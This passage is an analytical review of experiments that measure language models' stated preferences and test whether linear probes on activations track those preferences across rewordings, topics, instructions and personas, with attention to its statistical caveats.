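The robustness checks and the critic's experiment measure different things, so their results need not conflict. If both slopes equal a, a rate of 6.2 corresponds to a utility gap of 1.82a (ln 6.2 is 1.82), and a rate of 1.7 to a gap of 0.53a. Stating the loss therefore reduced the utility gap between US and Japanese lives by 1.29a, or about 0.5 if a is 0.4.

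Suppose a rewording raises the utilities of 25 out of 500 outcomes by 0.5, lowers another 25 by 0.5, and leaves the rest unchanged. If the original utilities have a standard deviation of 1 and the changes are unrelated to them, the two sets of utilities will still correlate at about 0.99. If all 500 move by 0.5, half up and half down, the correlation is about 0.89. Some readers would call that strong agreement, although shifts of this size could greatly change an exchange rate.

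Using only the groups in question might not help, because Pearson correlation ignores scale. In the critic's results, the logarithms of the three national values are 0.63, 0 and −1.83 with the original wording, and 0.19, 0 and −0.51 with the loss stated. These correlate above 0.999, and the correlation for the three religious groups is 0.96. Three points are too few to establish much, but the national values show that a correlation can be nearly perfect while the gaps shrink by more than two thirds.

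The rewording changes some predicted choices between different numbers of lives. Suppose GPT-4o has to choose between three US lives and one Japanese life. At a rate of 6.2 US lives per Japanese life, it would choose the Japanese life, but at 1.7 it would choose the three US lives. A probe that had learned the first set of utilities would get this choice wrong under the second wording, though it would still correctly predict that the model prefers one Japanese life to one US life.

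Both sides can be right. Mazeika and colleagues have good evidence that GPT-4o ranks very different outcomes similarly when the question changes superficially, but the critic also has good evidence that the precise trade-offs between similar outcomes depend on the wording. The headline claims about the value of human lives are about these precise trade-offs.

### What happens when the model can decline to choose?

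All of these questions force the model to state a preference. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) also let it express no preference. They had GPT-4o compare the value of lives in every pair of the 11 countries from the exchange-rate experiment, in both directions and three times each. One version used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and the other left out the middle point.

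GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison on the five-point scale, so all 11 countries received the same score, but its answers on the four-point scale produced a hierarchy of countries. Khan and colleagues (FAccT 2025) conclude that such answers are largely constructed in response to how researchers ask, and should not count as evidence of stable internal preferences.

The experiment differs from the original in that it averages ratings instead of fitting utilities to different numbers of lives, so it produces no exchange rates to compare with the original ones. Mazeika and colleagues had also noted that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's population when asked outright, and a neutral option gives the model an easy way to make the same denial.

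Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that models express indifference by always choosing the same letter. If GPT-4o were indifferent between the countries, averaging over both directions should have produced ties on the four-point scale too. The hierarchy suggests that the model has weak leanings that appear only when it has to choose. These leanings may be its real preferences, with "No preference" a polite way to avoid answering, or its considered answer may be neutral and the forced choice may amplify small associations with country names. The two scales alone can't show which explanation is right.

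These results show that a utility fitted to forced choices may not predict behaviour when the model can stay neutral. A probe trained on the forced choices would assign different values to the 11 countries, even though the model would treat them all alike if given a neutral option.

### Larger changes of context

Khan and colleagues also tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the human answers from 15 countries. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou likewise found that reordering survey choices led to inconsistent answers.

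We can't infer much about the 500 outcomes from either result, because the answers to a survey question are usually close together on a scale. Moving from "rather important" to "very important" is a much smaller change than switching from preferring a cure for a disease to preferring a coffee mug.

Another experiment by Khan and colleagues comes closer to a paired choice. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in two contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, to make 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The five models then evaluated both versions. Asking the models to reason before they rated the letters produced significant shifts on three dimensions, with effect sizes from 0.283 to 0.770. Asking them to answer as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also produced significant shifts on three, with effect sizes from 0.293 to 0.367. Changing the number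 of points on the rating scale had smaller effects, none above 0.088.

The two letters in each pair have nearly the same content, so these too are close choices. They are a reasonable guide to how a model might compare two similar job candidates, but a poor one to whether it would still prefer a scientific discovery to three hours of translation if the question were reworded.

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) study a bigger change to the question. They ask a model about a general principle, then present a concrete case in which each option corresponds to one side of that principle. In one example, GPT-4.1 says that employees should be paid according to their contribution. It attributes a colleague's demand for an equal bonus to self-interest when the colleague has contributed less, but when it is put in the colleague's position, it chooses the explanation that performance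 is hard to measure.

Across 23 principles, the probability of following a principle differed between the general question and the concrete cases by an average of 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The difference varied widely between principles, from 0.061 to 1 for GPT-4.1.

These figures probably overstate the effect of context. The measure takes absolute differences, so random variation can only increase it. Suppose a model follows a principle exactly half the time in both settings, and a researcher estimates each probability from ten answers. The two estimates will still differ by about 0.18 on average.

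Many of the concrete cases also differ in substance from the general questions they are matched with. One general question is whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner. In the matching case, the model plays Peter, who earns $80,000, and has to say which of two women he likes. A model could believe that most people care more about looks and still have Peter choose the higher earner without contradicting itself.

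The most informative cases change only one detail. GPT-4.1 has Peter choose the more attractive partner, but when the character is Kate, with the same looks and income, it has her choose the partner who earns more. Its explanation refers to compatibility and doesn't mention gender, so it wouldn't reveal why the model's preference changed.

Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, though it chose between options in the concrete cases. As with GPT-4o and the 11 countries, whether a preference appears depends partly on how easily the model can avoid stating one.

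A small experiment on newer models broadly agrees with the exchange-rate results. The experimenter had GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 choose between 12 tasks, ranging from writing a poem to planning an attack on nuclear power plants. The models answered freely in one condition and had to return a choice in a fixed format in the other. The experimenter set the value of doing nothing to zero. Each task's value had the same sign in both conditions, but some values differed by more than the statistical uncertainty. When they could answer freely, both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks, which left little data on how they rank those tasks.

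That experiment used five wordings of the question and pooled the answers. Pooling is a sensible way to get utilities that depend less on any one wording, but it doesn't show how much the utilities differ between wordings.

The name used for a group can matter as much as the wording of the question. In a later application of the exchange-rate method, "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" received very different values, although both phrases refer to the same people. One explanation is that models respond to the tone of a description as well as to what it describes. A probe could easily pick up that tone, and so could a text encoder that has no preferences.

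### What this means for probes

None of these experiments tests a probe. Mazeika and colleagues checked the rewordings on closed models but trained their probes on open ones. The critic, the experimenter with the 12 tasks, and Gu and colleagues used only closed models. Khan and colleagues included Llama 3.1 405B but didn't examine its activations.

The original probe reads the activations while the model processes a single outcome, without the question. Changing only the question, as in the phrasing and label tests, therefore leaves those activations and the probe's estimates the same, even if the model's preferences change. A probe that perfectly reproduced the utilities from the original question would correlate with those from the new question exactly as well as the two sets of utilities correlate with each other.

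Translating an outcome or using a new name for a group, by contrast, changes the outcome's text and therefore the activations. The probe's estimate might then change in line with the model's new choices, stay the same, or change for an unrelated reason. We can't infer from the correlations for GPT-4o which of these would happen in Llama.

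## Does a probe trained on some topics predict choices on others?

In a paper posted in May 2026 and since revised, Gilg and colleagues trained probes on some topics and applied them to others, a test that *Utility Engineering* lacks. They used two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's larger Qwen-3.5-122B, and 6,000 tasks from five public collections. About three quarters of the tasks come in roughly equal parts from WildChat (messages that real people sent to ChatGPT), Alpaca (short everyday instructions) and MATH (competition problems). About 15% come from STRESS-TEST, whose prompts put a model's values in conflict, and about 10% from BailBench, a set of harmful requests.

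The probe in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reads activations from a single request but predicts choices between two, so it links two formats even when the topic stays the same. The choice prompt requires the model to begin its reply with "Task A:" or "Task B:" and then complete the task it named, while the single request doesn't suggest a choice at all. If the probe succeeds, the activations from a single request carry information about whether the model would choose that request over others.

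This bears on a commenter's objection to the earlier write-up, that the probe may detect only which text is "likely to appear in the answer" and so would work equally well for any selection between two passages. Gilg replied that the probe reads activations from one task at a time, so it can't be detecting which of two tasks the model is about to write about. That answers the objection as the commenter put it, but it doesn't rule out a weaker version. The activations for a single request could encode how readily the model will carry it out, and this might predict its choices fairly well.

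The training and test utilities also come from the same choice question, so a high score doesn't show that the probe would predict choices if the question were worded differently.

### Leaving out a topic

Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tasks into 14 topics, such as maths, coding, fiction and harmful requests. The boundaries are a little blurred, as Claude and Google's Gemini agreed on the main topic for 88.2% of the 2,822 tasks compared. Gilg and colleagues then trained a probe on 13 topics, used it to predict utilities on the remaining one, and repeated this until every topic had been left out once. They pooled the predictions and correlated them with the fitted utilities.

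| Model | All topics in training | Tested topic left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

Qwen's probe loses more accuracy than Gemma's on new topics, though both drops in correlation look small. The squared correlation is the share of the variance in utilities that a straight-line prediction accounts for. The unexplained share rises from 25% on familiar topics to 30% on new ones for Gemma, and from 11% to 24% for Qwen. Qwen's probe is still the more accurate of the two on new topics, but much of its advantage over Gemma's on familiar topics seems to come from details that don't carry over.

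The scores in the right-hand column are much better evidence than those in the left. If topics accounted for half the variance in utilities, a probe that only recognised topics, like the one that distinguished maths from jingles, would score 0.71 (the square root of a half) on topics it was trained on. It should fail on topics it wasn't trained on, but the probes for Gemma and Qwen don't.

Even when a topic is left out of training, similar topics can remain. Without harmful requests, the probe can still learn from questions about security and the law, some of which the model also avoids. Without maths, it can still learn from coding. The probe might therefore assign an unseen topic roughly the right level of utility because it resembles a topic in the training data.

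Pooling predictions across topics also raises a probe's score if it gets each topic's average utility right, however well or badly it predicts differences within topics. Those averages matter most for finding out whether a model prefers harmless tasks to harmful ones, but anyone who wants to know which of two maths problems it prefers needs the correlation within maths.

### Leaving out a dataset

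Topics overlap heavily with collections, since competition maths comes from one collection and most of the plainly harmful requests come from another. A probe could therefore pick up a collection's style instead of its subject. To see how much the result depends on any one collection, Gilg and colleagues removed each in turn from the training data for Gemma's probe, along with every comparison that involved its tasks. They then refitted the utilities of the remaining tasks, trained a new probe, and compared both with the originals.

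| Collection removed | Correlation of new and old utilities | Cosine of new and old probe directions |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.945 | 0.830 |
| Alpaca | 0.931 | 0.705 |
| MATH | 0.935 | 0.748 |
| BailBench | 0.990 | 0.959 |
| STRESS-TEST | 0.974 | 0.801 |

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions in Gemma's 5,376-dimensional residual stream would almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so even 0.705 is far above chance. But it corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so training without the everyday instructions in Alpaca produces a noticeably different direction.

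Removing BailBench hardly changes the direction, even though its harmful requests are Gemma's least favourite tasks. This is partly because BailBench is the smallest collection, but removing STRESS-TEST, which is only about one and a half times as large, turns the direction much further. So the probe doesn't seem to be mainly a detector of openly harmful requests. It could still depend on milder cases, because many STRESS-TEST prompts push the model towards something ethically doubtful.

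In these refits, the utilities of the remaining tasks stay about the same and the probe keeps much of its direction. This shows stability, which isn't quite the same as transfer. The refits don't measure how accurate a probe trained without Alpaca is when tested on Alpaca tasks, which would be the closest match to the test with topics left out.

### What a text encoder and a base model can predict

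A probe that works on new topics could still be using descriptive features, if those features are general enough. For example, "asks for help with deceiving someone" describes a task, and it would help predict preferences in marketing, politics and romance. The comparison with a text encoder estimates how well such features predict preferences on their own.

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports cross-topic results for the utilities of the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-27B. With 12 topics, a probe on that model's own activations reached a correlation of 0.82 on topics left out of training, compared with 0.86 when the training data included all topics. A probe on the small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 reached only 0.35 across topics, so the content of a task seems to leave much of the variation in these utilities unexplained.

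Much of this gap came from the weakness of the encoder, which has only 22 million parameters. A commenter pointed this out and suggested Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which has several hundred times as many. With that encoder, the score rose almost to the 0.63 reached by the third probe, which used activations from the base version of Gemma. The share of variance that content alone can predict rose from 12% to nearly 40%, compared with 67% for the instruction-tuned model. An even better encoder might raise that share further, so the remaining gap is an upper limit on what the model's own valuations contribute.

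In the later paper by Gilg and colleagues, the probes on Gemma and Qwen beat the larger encoder on both correlation and pairwise accuracy, and their lead grows when topics are left out of training. One would expect this if the models' activations hold more than descriptive information, because a purely descriptive probe should lose more on an unfamiliar topic. But the encoder's probe learns from the same utilities, and Gilg and colleagues accept that it may also pick up some evaluative structure, since any good model of language has to represent words of praise and blame. To the extent that it does, the comparison understates how much of the signal is evaluative.

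Pairwise accuracy should also be judged against a ceiling. In the earlier work, the fitted utilities accounted for only about 87% of Gemma's choices, so no probe trained on them could be expected to do better. Guessing would get 50%, so the probe's 77% is 27 points above chance, out of a possible 37.

The 0.63 from the base model is harder to interpret. A base model is a network trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text, before the further training that turns it into an assistant. Nobody asked the base version of Gemma to choose between tasks. The probe takes its activations and predicts the choices of the instruction-tuned version. The result therefore shows only that the base model's activations contain information from which a linear probe can predict these preferences, not that the base model has them.

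*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* offers two explanations. The first is that a base model learns to represent what the character it is writing would value, because this helps it predict what the character says next, and later training reuses this mechanism for the Assistant. The second is that base models learn complicated descriptive features that happen to correlate with value. For example, an animal's brain might represent "this action leads to food" without representing food as good, and a probe for that representation would predict the animal's choices well.

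The larger encoder's score supports the second explanation, at least for most of the 0.63. The encoder scores almost as high, even though it turns text into numbers and doesn't write as any character. The base model may have evaluative representations, but its score is weak evidence for them.

The rise from 0.63 to 0.82 after instruction tuning is largest for harmful requests, security and legal questions, sensitive creative writing, maths and coding. Companies give all of these topics special attention when they train assistants. We would expect this pattern if that training gave the model preferences and the probe could read them.

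The commenters' second objection is that the two probes read from different positions. The probe for the instruction-tuned model used the marker that opens the model's turn. A base model has had no training on such markers, so its probe used the last token of the task, which might be a question mark or the final word of a long story. During post-training, a model may learn to gather a summary of the whole request at the turn boundary, where it has to start its answer. The instruction-tuned model's probe would then predict choices better because it reads a better summary, even if that summary contained no preferences.

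Gilg raised this possibility in the discussion, and the commenter agreed that the comparison can't rule it out. Averaging over a task's tokens gives a weaker score even within the instruction-tuned Gemma, which makes the possibility more plausible. Averaging in both models would be fairer to the base model, but it wouldn't settle whether instruction tuning adds preferences or a better description.

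The commenter proposed a way to test whether activations contain something specific to a model's preferences. The test uses two models, A and B, with different preferences, and four probes, one for predicting each model's choices from each model's activations. If A merely summarises tasks better, its activations should predict B's choices better than B's own activations do. But if each model's choices are easiest to predict from its own activations, those activations contain something specific to that model's preferences. Gilg noted that most models have similar preferences, so the test would need two models that disagree enough.

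### A third model

The same write-up repeats the procedure on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The best probe, at layer 18, reached a correlation of 0.915 on held-out tasks, slightly above the figure for Gemma. It did poorly on safety-related topics and, strangely, did better on them when they were left out of its training data.

A failure to generalise should have produced the opposite result. The likely explanation is that GPT-OSS-120B often refuses to do either task. Refusal rates were about 35% for harmful requests, 34% for security and legal questions and 26% for attempts to manipulate the model. Each refusal leaves less information about which task the model prefers, so the fitted utilities on these topics are unreliable, and training on them may hurt the probe more than it helps. A low score on a topic can therefore come from bad utilities as well as from a bad probe.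 More comparisons on those topics, or a separate score for tasks that the model rarely refuses, would help distinguish these causes.

### Removing the direction and training again

In a four-step experiment, Gilg and colleagues removed the probe's direction from Gemma's activations. The results are the strongest evidence that a probe's score on the topics it was trained on can mislead.

1. Train a probe in the usual way and scale its weights to a vector w of length 1.
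2. For each task, take the activations h and subtract the part that lies along w. The result is h′ = h − (w·h)w, where w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries.
3. Train a new probe on h′.
4. Remove the new probe's direction too, and repeat.

With two activations, h might be (2, 1) and w might be (0.6, 0.8). Then w·h is 2, and subtracting 2w from h leaves (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of this with w is zero, so the first probe would give every task the same score after this step. Any success of the second probe must come from other directions.

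Gilg and colleagues measured correlations at layer 32 after removing each direction. The correlation on new tasks from familiar topics barely fell, even after several removals. But the correlation on a topic left out of training, averaged over 13 topics, collapsed as soon as they removed the first direction.

To see how this can happen, suppose Gemma's activations contain one number that rises with the model's preference for a task, whatever the topic, and thousands of others that record details such as "this is a geometry problem" or "this story has a happy ending". The first probe relies mostly on the general number. Once that number is removed, the second probe can still learn from its training data how much geometry and happy endings each affect the preference, so it predicts well for new geometry problems and new stories. But if the training data contain no maths, it can't learn the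 effect of geometry, and its predictions for maths are of little use.

So two probes can score almost the same on familiar topics while only one of them predicts choices well on unfamiliar ones. We can't tell which kind of probe we have from an ordinary held-out correlation of 0.87. We also can't tell from the 85% accuracy that *Utility Engineering* reports, because its test outcomes come from the same list as its training data.

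Gilg and colleagues conclude that the first direction carries the part of the preference signal that generalises, and that the later ones encode "topic-specific confounds". The first conclusion follows fairly directly. In the same appendix, they also applied the second direction to activations under about 20 different persona prompts, and it predicted the new preferences almost as well as the first did, with a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.58. A fixed marker for a topic such as geometry wouldn't change with the persona, so this result counts against reading the later directions as fixed markers of subject matter. The second direction may combine the topic with the current persona's attitude to it, which would make it evaluative but narrow.

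The paper therefore claims only that a general preference direction exists, not that it is the only direction with information about preferences.

### From tasks to true and false statements

All 14 topics consist of tasks, so Gilg and colleagues also applied the same probes to about 500 true and about 500 false common-sense claims from CREAK. They kept only claims that both models judged correctly three times out of three, so that the test wouldn't depend on gaps in the models' knowledge. In one version of the test, a user asks the model to say the claim, and in the other, the claim appears as an answer the model has supposedly already given to a question.

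The probes score true claims higher than false ones by an average of about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, a random true claim will score higher than a random false one about 91% of the time on Gemma and 82% on Qwen. Neither probe's training data included truth labels.

Gilg and colleagues count this as evidence that the direction is evaluative. They think an evaluative representation should have a consistent meaning in very different contexts, because things that have little else in common, such as true statements and enjoyable tasks, can all be good.

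One reason for caution is that "say this false sentence" is itself a task, and an assistant trained to be honest might well rank it below "say this true sentence". The version with a user's request is therefore closer to the probe's training data than it looks. The version with a ready-made answer is further from that data, because the model is no longer reading a request when the probe takes its score.

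Second, on the ready-made answers, the text encoder's probe separates true from false claims about as clearly as the probes on the models' activations do. An encoder trained on a vast amount of text has presumably learned which common-sense claims are plausible, and a probe trained on utilities evidently uses that information. The test therefore shows that the utilities are broadly connected with truth, but not that the connection depends on the model's own valuations. The reversal of Gemma's ordering when a prompt casts it as a compulsive liar is more informative, because the ordering wouldn't reverse if it only recorded what is true.

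### An axis for what is good and what is true

In separate work, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found a similar connection by starting from opinions instead of tasks. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, they gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct value statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and had it answer "A" for support or "B" for opposition. They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the activations varied most.

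At layer 28, this direction accounts for 26.3% of the variance, and a statement's position on it correlates at 0.892 with the model's decision. Unlike the preference vector, it is computed from the activations alone, without using the choices. When the model instead rated its support from 0 to 9, the leading direction was similar, correlating at 0.761 with the one from the two-way choice.

Lu and colleagues then compared the original direction with two others. They got one by asking the model whether single words, such as "gain" and "loss", are positive or negative, and the other by asking whether statements about the alphabet, such as "a comes before b", are right or wrong. Scores on the original direction correlated at 0.964 with scores on the word direction and 0.995 with scores on the alphabet direction. Lu and colleagues call the shared direction the Valence-Assent Axis, where valence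 is how good something is and assent is agreement with a claim. Adding this direction to the activations changed how the model judged the sentiment of news headlines.

The two directions differ noticeably, despite the correlation of 0.995. The direction vectors themselves correlate at only 0.640 for the alphabet and 0.556 for the words. Across all eight models that Lu and colleagues tested, these correlations range from 0.382 to 0.804 for the alphabet and from 0.327 to 0.684 for the words.

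Both sets of numbers can be right because the scores fall into two clumps. Suppose that "right" and "wrong" statements lie ten within-clump standard deviations apart on each of two directions, and that the two scores are uncorrelated within each clump. The overall correlation would still be 0.96. Scores on any two directions that cleanly separate the same clumps will be almost perfectly correlated, whatever the angle between the directions. The results support a component common to all three judgements, along with much that is specific to each.

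### Value or acceptability?

These findings are consistent with a utility probe detecting either of two signals. One is general value, which would be high for good tasks, good outcomes and true statements. The other is assent or acceptability, which would be high for true claims, opinions the model supports and requests it would carry out. The two signals would predict many of the same choices.

The data from Lu and colleagues suggest that the axis tracks what the model assents to more than what is true. In seven of the eight models, a statement's position on the axis predicts the model's own answer about the alphabet better than it predicts the correct answer. The clearest case is Gemma-2-9B, which gets only 51% of these questions right. When one statement is called right by the model and another is called wrong, the axis always puts them in the expected order. When one is actually right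 and the other actually wrong, it does so about 71% of the time. The exception is the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, where the axis predicts the correct answer almost perfectly (99.9%) and the model's answer slightly less well (93.8%). In that model, the axis appears to separate right statements from wrong ones more accurately than the model's stated answers do.

The design of Lu and colleagues' method also favours this interpretation. Each of the three judgements ends in a verdict that is either favourable ("support", "positive" or "right") or unfavourable, and they read the activations just before the model gives it. A direction that encoded "about to give a favourable verdict" would produce most of their results. They themselves describe the axis as a control signal for assent and expect it to have little influence on a question like 3 + 8, where there is nothing to endorse or reject.

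The preference vector is less open to this explanation. A user who asks for a story isn't asking for a verdict, and the probe reads the activations before the model has produced any reply. The activations could still encode acceptability, since an assistant has to decide whether to comply with a request before it starts. But acceptability alone would only separate the tasks the model will do from those it won't, and would do little to predict how it ranks the tasks it would readily do. The refit without BailBench drops most of the openly unacceptable requests and hardly changes the direction, which is mild evidence that the vector reflects more than acceptability.

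Nobody has compared the two directions within a single model. Gilg and colleagues call the Valence-Assent Axis closely related work, but they studied Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, while Lu and colleagues used eight older models. Computing both directions in one model would take little effort. The alphabet results show why reporting the angle between the directions, as well as the correlation of their scores, would be important.

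Statements that are true but unwelcome, such as "millions of people have malaria", would help separate truth from valence, but they wouldn't fully separate assent from preference, because a model that prefers to be honest has a reason to favour saying them. Pairs of harmless tasks make a cleaner test. Gemma would rarely refuse either a geometry problem or a request for a shopping list, so both are acceptable, but it may choose one nine times out of ten. If the probe ranks such pairs correctly in a topic it wasn't trained on, acceptability can't explain its success.

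## Does the probe follow when instructions or personas change what the model prefers?

Keeping the task fixed and adding a line such as "You hate cheese" is a more direct test than switching to a new topic. The added line changes the model's choices but not a score computed from the task alone. Gilg and colleagues read the activations after the model has processed both the added line and the task, so their probe's score can change too, and the test is whether it changes with the choices.

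This doesn't rule out every descriptive explanation. For example, the activations could simply record that the prompt and the task both mention cheese. The more convincing tests therefore compare two prompts that name the same subject but express opposite attitudes to it.

### Stated likes and dislikes

The easiest test, in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, uses eight subjects, including cheese, cats, gardening and rainy weather. For each subject, Gilg wrote one prompt in favour of it, one prompt against it and six tasks about it. He then measured how much each prompt changed Gemma's probability of choosing each task, and how much it changed the probe's score for that task. The two changes correlated at 0.65 across all tasks and at about 0.95 on the tasks about the subject in the prompt. Gilg and colleagues later found the same pattern on Qwen.

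The correlation of 0.95 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it pools prompts for and against. Suppose the change in the probe's score and the change in the model's preference both cluster around +1 after "You adore cheese" and around −1 after "You hate cheese", with a standard deviation of 0.23 within each cluster. The overall correlation would be 0.95 even if the two changes were unrelated within each cluster. The result shows that the probe gets the direction of the change right, but it is little evidence that the probe gets the size right.

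As a harder test, Gilg also fitted new utilities under each prompt. These correlated at only 0.11 with the default utilities, so a probe that ignored the prompts would have predicted them very poorly. The default probe did clearly better. Its predictions correlated with the new utilities at 0.63, with a pairwise accuracy of 66%, though both figures were well below the 0.86 and 77% it reached without a prompt.

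The next tests create a conflict between preferences. In the one-sided version, the prompt still says "You hate cheese", but the task is a maths problem about cheese, and Gemma normally likes maths. In the opposing version, one prompt pairs a love of cheese with a dislike of maths, and its partner reverses both. Changes in probe score correlated with changes in choice probability at 0.86 in the one-sided version and at 0.88 across the 48 opposing prompts.

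If a prompt praises cheese and disparages maths, its two halves conflict when the task is a maths problem about cheese. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the probe reads how the model resolves this conflict. The correlations support this only in part, because they cover every task that matches either half of the prompt, including tasks like a story about cheese, where the remark about maths doesn't apply. A separate score for the tasks where both halves apply would show how well the probe predicts which half the model follows.

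### One sentence in a biography

The finest-grained test uses pairs of ten-sentence biographies that differ in only one sentence. One version might end with "You are fascinated by TED talks on AI" and the other with "You find TED talks on AI painfully dull". The test covers 20 such interests in each of two basic biographies, for a total of 40 comparisons, each over the same 50 tasks. If the probe follows the edit, its score for the task that matches the interest should change the most between the two versions.

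On Gemma, the matching task ranked first out of 50 in 36 of the 40 comparisons, compared with about one expected by chance. In the other four, it ranked second, behind a similar task. On Qwen, it ranked first in 26 of 28 comparisons, and both misses involved the same maths problem.

Both versions name the same interest, so the mention alone can't explain the probe's success. The probe has to respond to the difference between fascination and boredom and connect it to the right task. Gilg and colleagues say that any descriptive probe should be unaffected by the edit. That seems too strong, because a text encoder that processes the whole prompt also receives the changed sentence, and might represent a match between a stated interest and a task. They don't report how well an encoder scores on the biographies. That score would show how much of the success requires a model that makes choices.

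Picking out the matching task is also easier than predicting how the edit affects the other 49 tasks. Across all the tasks, changes in probe score correlated with changes in choices at 0.62 on Gemma and 0.63 on Qwen.

### Seven personas

A persona can change preferences across the whole set of tasks at once, and how informative it is depends on how much it changes them. The simulated politicians in *Utility Engineering* illustrate this. Mazeika and colleagues put a line such as "You are Joe Biden" before their usual question. The correlation between two politicians' utilities ranged from 0.13, for Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, to 0.98, for Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

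They didn't test a probe on these personas. A probe trained on Sanders and tested on Ocasio-Cortez could have scored very well without responding to the change of name. The test would only have been informative for a pair whose preferences differ more, such as Sanders and Trump.

Gilg and colleagues chose their personas with this in mind. They measured Gemma's utilities under 15 persona prompts on 500 tasks, grouped the personas by their preferences, and took one from each group. The final set consists of the Assistant and six others:

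- a mathematician who wants problems with provable answers
- a strategist who seeks influence and despises servile work
- a contrarian who avoids whatever most people would choose
- a slacker who wants the task that takes least effort
- Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences and likes to reflect on them
- an evil character, Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake.

No two of the seven personas have utilities that correlate above 0.51. The Assistant has no persona prompt, but that doesn't seem to make it unusual, since adding "You are a helpful assistant" gave utilities that correlated with the originals at 0.975.

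The probe trained on the Assistant predicted each of the other six personas better than the baseline, which is the correlation between that persona's utilities and the Assistant's. The most striking case is Evil, where the baseline is −0.146. A probe that kept predicting the Assistant's preferences should therefore score slightly below zero on Evil, but this one scored +0.243. Probes trained on the other personas also beat the corresponding baselines, so the result holds for all 42 pairings of a training persona with a different test persona.

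A correlation of 0.243 is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variance in the evil persona's utilities. If the predictions and the utilities both follow bell curves, the probe would put two random tasks in the right order about 58% of the time, compared with about 45% for the Assistant's own utilities. With 1,000 test tasks, the result is very unlikely to be luck, but the probe is too inaccurate to forecast the evil persona's individual choices. The average correlation over all 42 combinations is about 0.44, which accounts for 19% of the variance.

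### Could a score that ignores the persona beat the baseline?

Gilg and colleagues say that if the probe were only predicting the Assistant's preferences, the utility correlation would bound its accuracy. That would be true if the probe matched the Assistant's utilities perfectly, but it doesn't, and its errors affect whether the bound holds.

Suppose the Assistant's utility for a task is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance, one for how interesting the task is and one for how harmless it is. An evil persona also likes interesting tasks but prefers harmful ones, so that the two sets of utilities have a correlation of zero. A probe that detected only how interesting a task is would correlate at 0.71 with both sets and easily beat the baseline without responding to the persona.

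The real probe is a much better copy than that, with a correlation of about 0.87 with the Assistant's utilities. But given that correlation and the −0.146 between the two personas, a completely fixed score could still correlate with the evil persona's utilities at up to about 0.37. The observed 0.243 is within that range. A fixed score is unlikely to produce the pattern across all 42 combinations by accident, but it could do so systematically if probes tend to learn what personas have in common and miss what is specific to each.

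A simple control would be to apply the Assistant's probe to the same tasks without the persona prompt and correlate those scores with the evil persona's utilities. If the correlation were much lower than 0.243, the improvement would have to come from activations that changed with the persona. The paper instead compares the probe with the Assistant's utilities, so the size of that improvement is unknown.

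### Harmful tasks under an evil persona

In another experiment, the probe's score does change with the persona while the task stays the same. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless rewrites on the same topics. They gave Gemma each request with a ready-made reply that fulfilled it, then read the probe's score at the end of the reply. On average, the harmful versions scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones under the Assistant persona, but 1.15 higher under the evil persona.

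Text encoders also respond to the persona prompt. The difference measured by the encoder's probe went from −3.23 to −1.01, so about two thirds of the gap disappeared without any model making a choice. The encoder didn't reproduce the change of sign. Aura's prompt narrowed the gap on Gemma without reversing it, which suggests that the reversal depends on what the persona values, not just on the presence of a persona prompt.

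The reversal appears in only one of the four combinations that Gilg and colleagues tested:

| Where the probe reads | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| End of the user's request | gap shrinks, same sign | gap shrinks, same sign |
| End of the ready-made reply | sign reverses | gap shrinks, same sign |

The failure on Gemma at the end of the request is more troubling, because the probe was trained at that position and predicts the evil persona's utilities there. Harmless requests still score higher there on average, even though the persona's favourite tasks are harmful. This fits the low correlation of 0.243.

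Another possible explanation, when activations are read after a reply, is that the direction represents how well the reply suits the character rather than how much the character likes the task. Either kind of direction would reverse in the same way between the Assistant and Damien Kross, because a harmful reply is out of character for the Assistant and a kind one is out of character for Kross.

Results on other subjects are also mixed. The compulsive-liar prompt moves Gemma's gap between true and false claims from +1.9 to −1.84 standard deviations at the end of the request, but the changes on Qwen are smaller. The encoder's ordering of true and false claims also reverses when the prompt says to always lie, which makes a reversal on this subject weaker evidence of evaluation. On political statements, Qwen's scores reverse cleanly between a Democrat and a Republican persona, while Gemma's separate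 the statements strongly under the Democrat persona and hardly at all under the Republican one.

### How far the probe follows

When a probe trained on one persona is applied to another, its predictions on average still resemble the old persona's utilities more than the new one's. Among the 30 combinations that leave out the Assistant, the predictions have an average correlation of 0.67 with the utilities of the persona that supplied the training data, but only 0.43 with those of the persona in the test. If the probe followed the change of persona completely, its predictions would resemble the new persona's utilities far more than the old one's.

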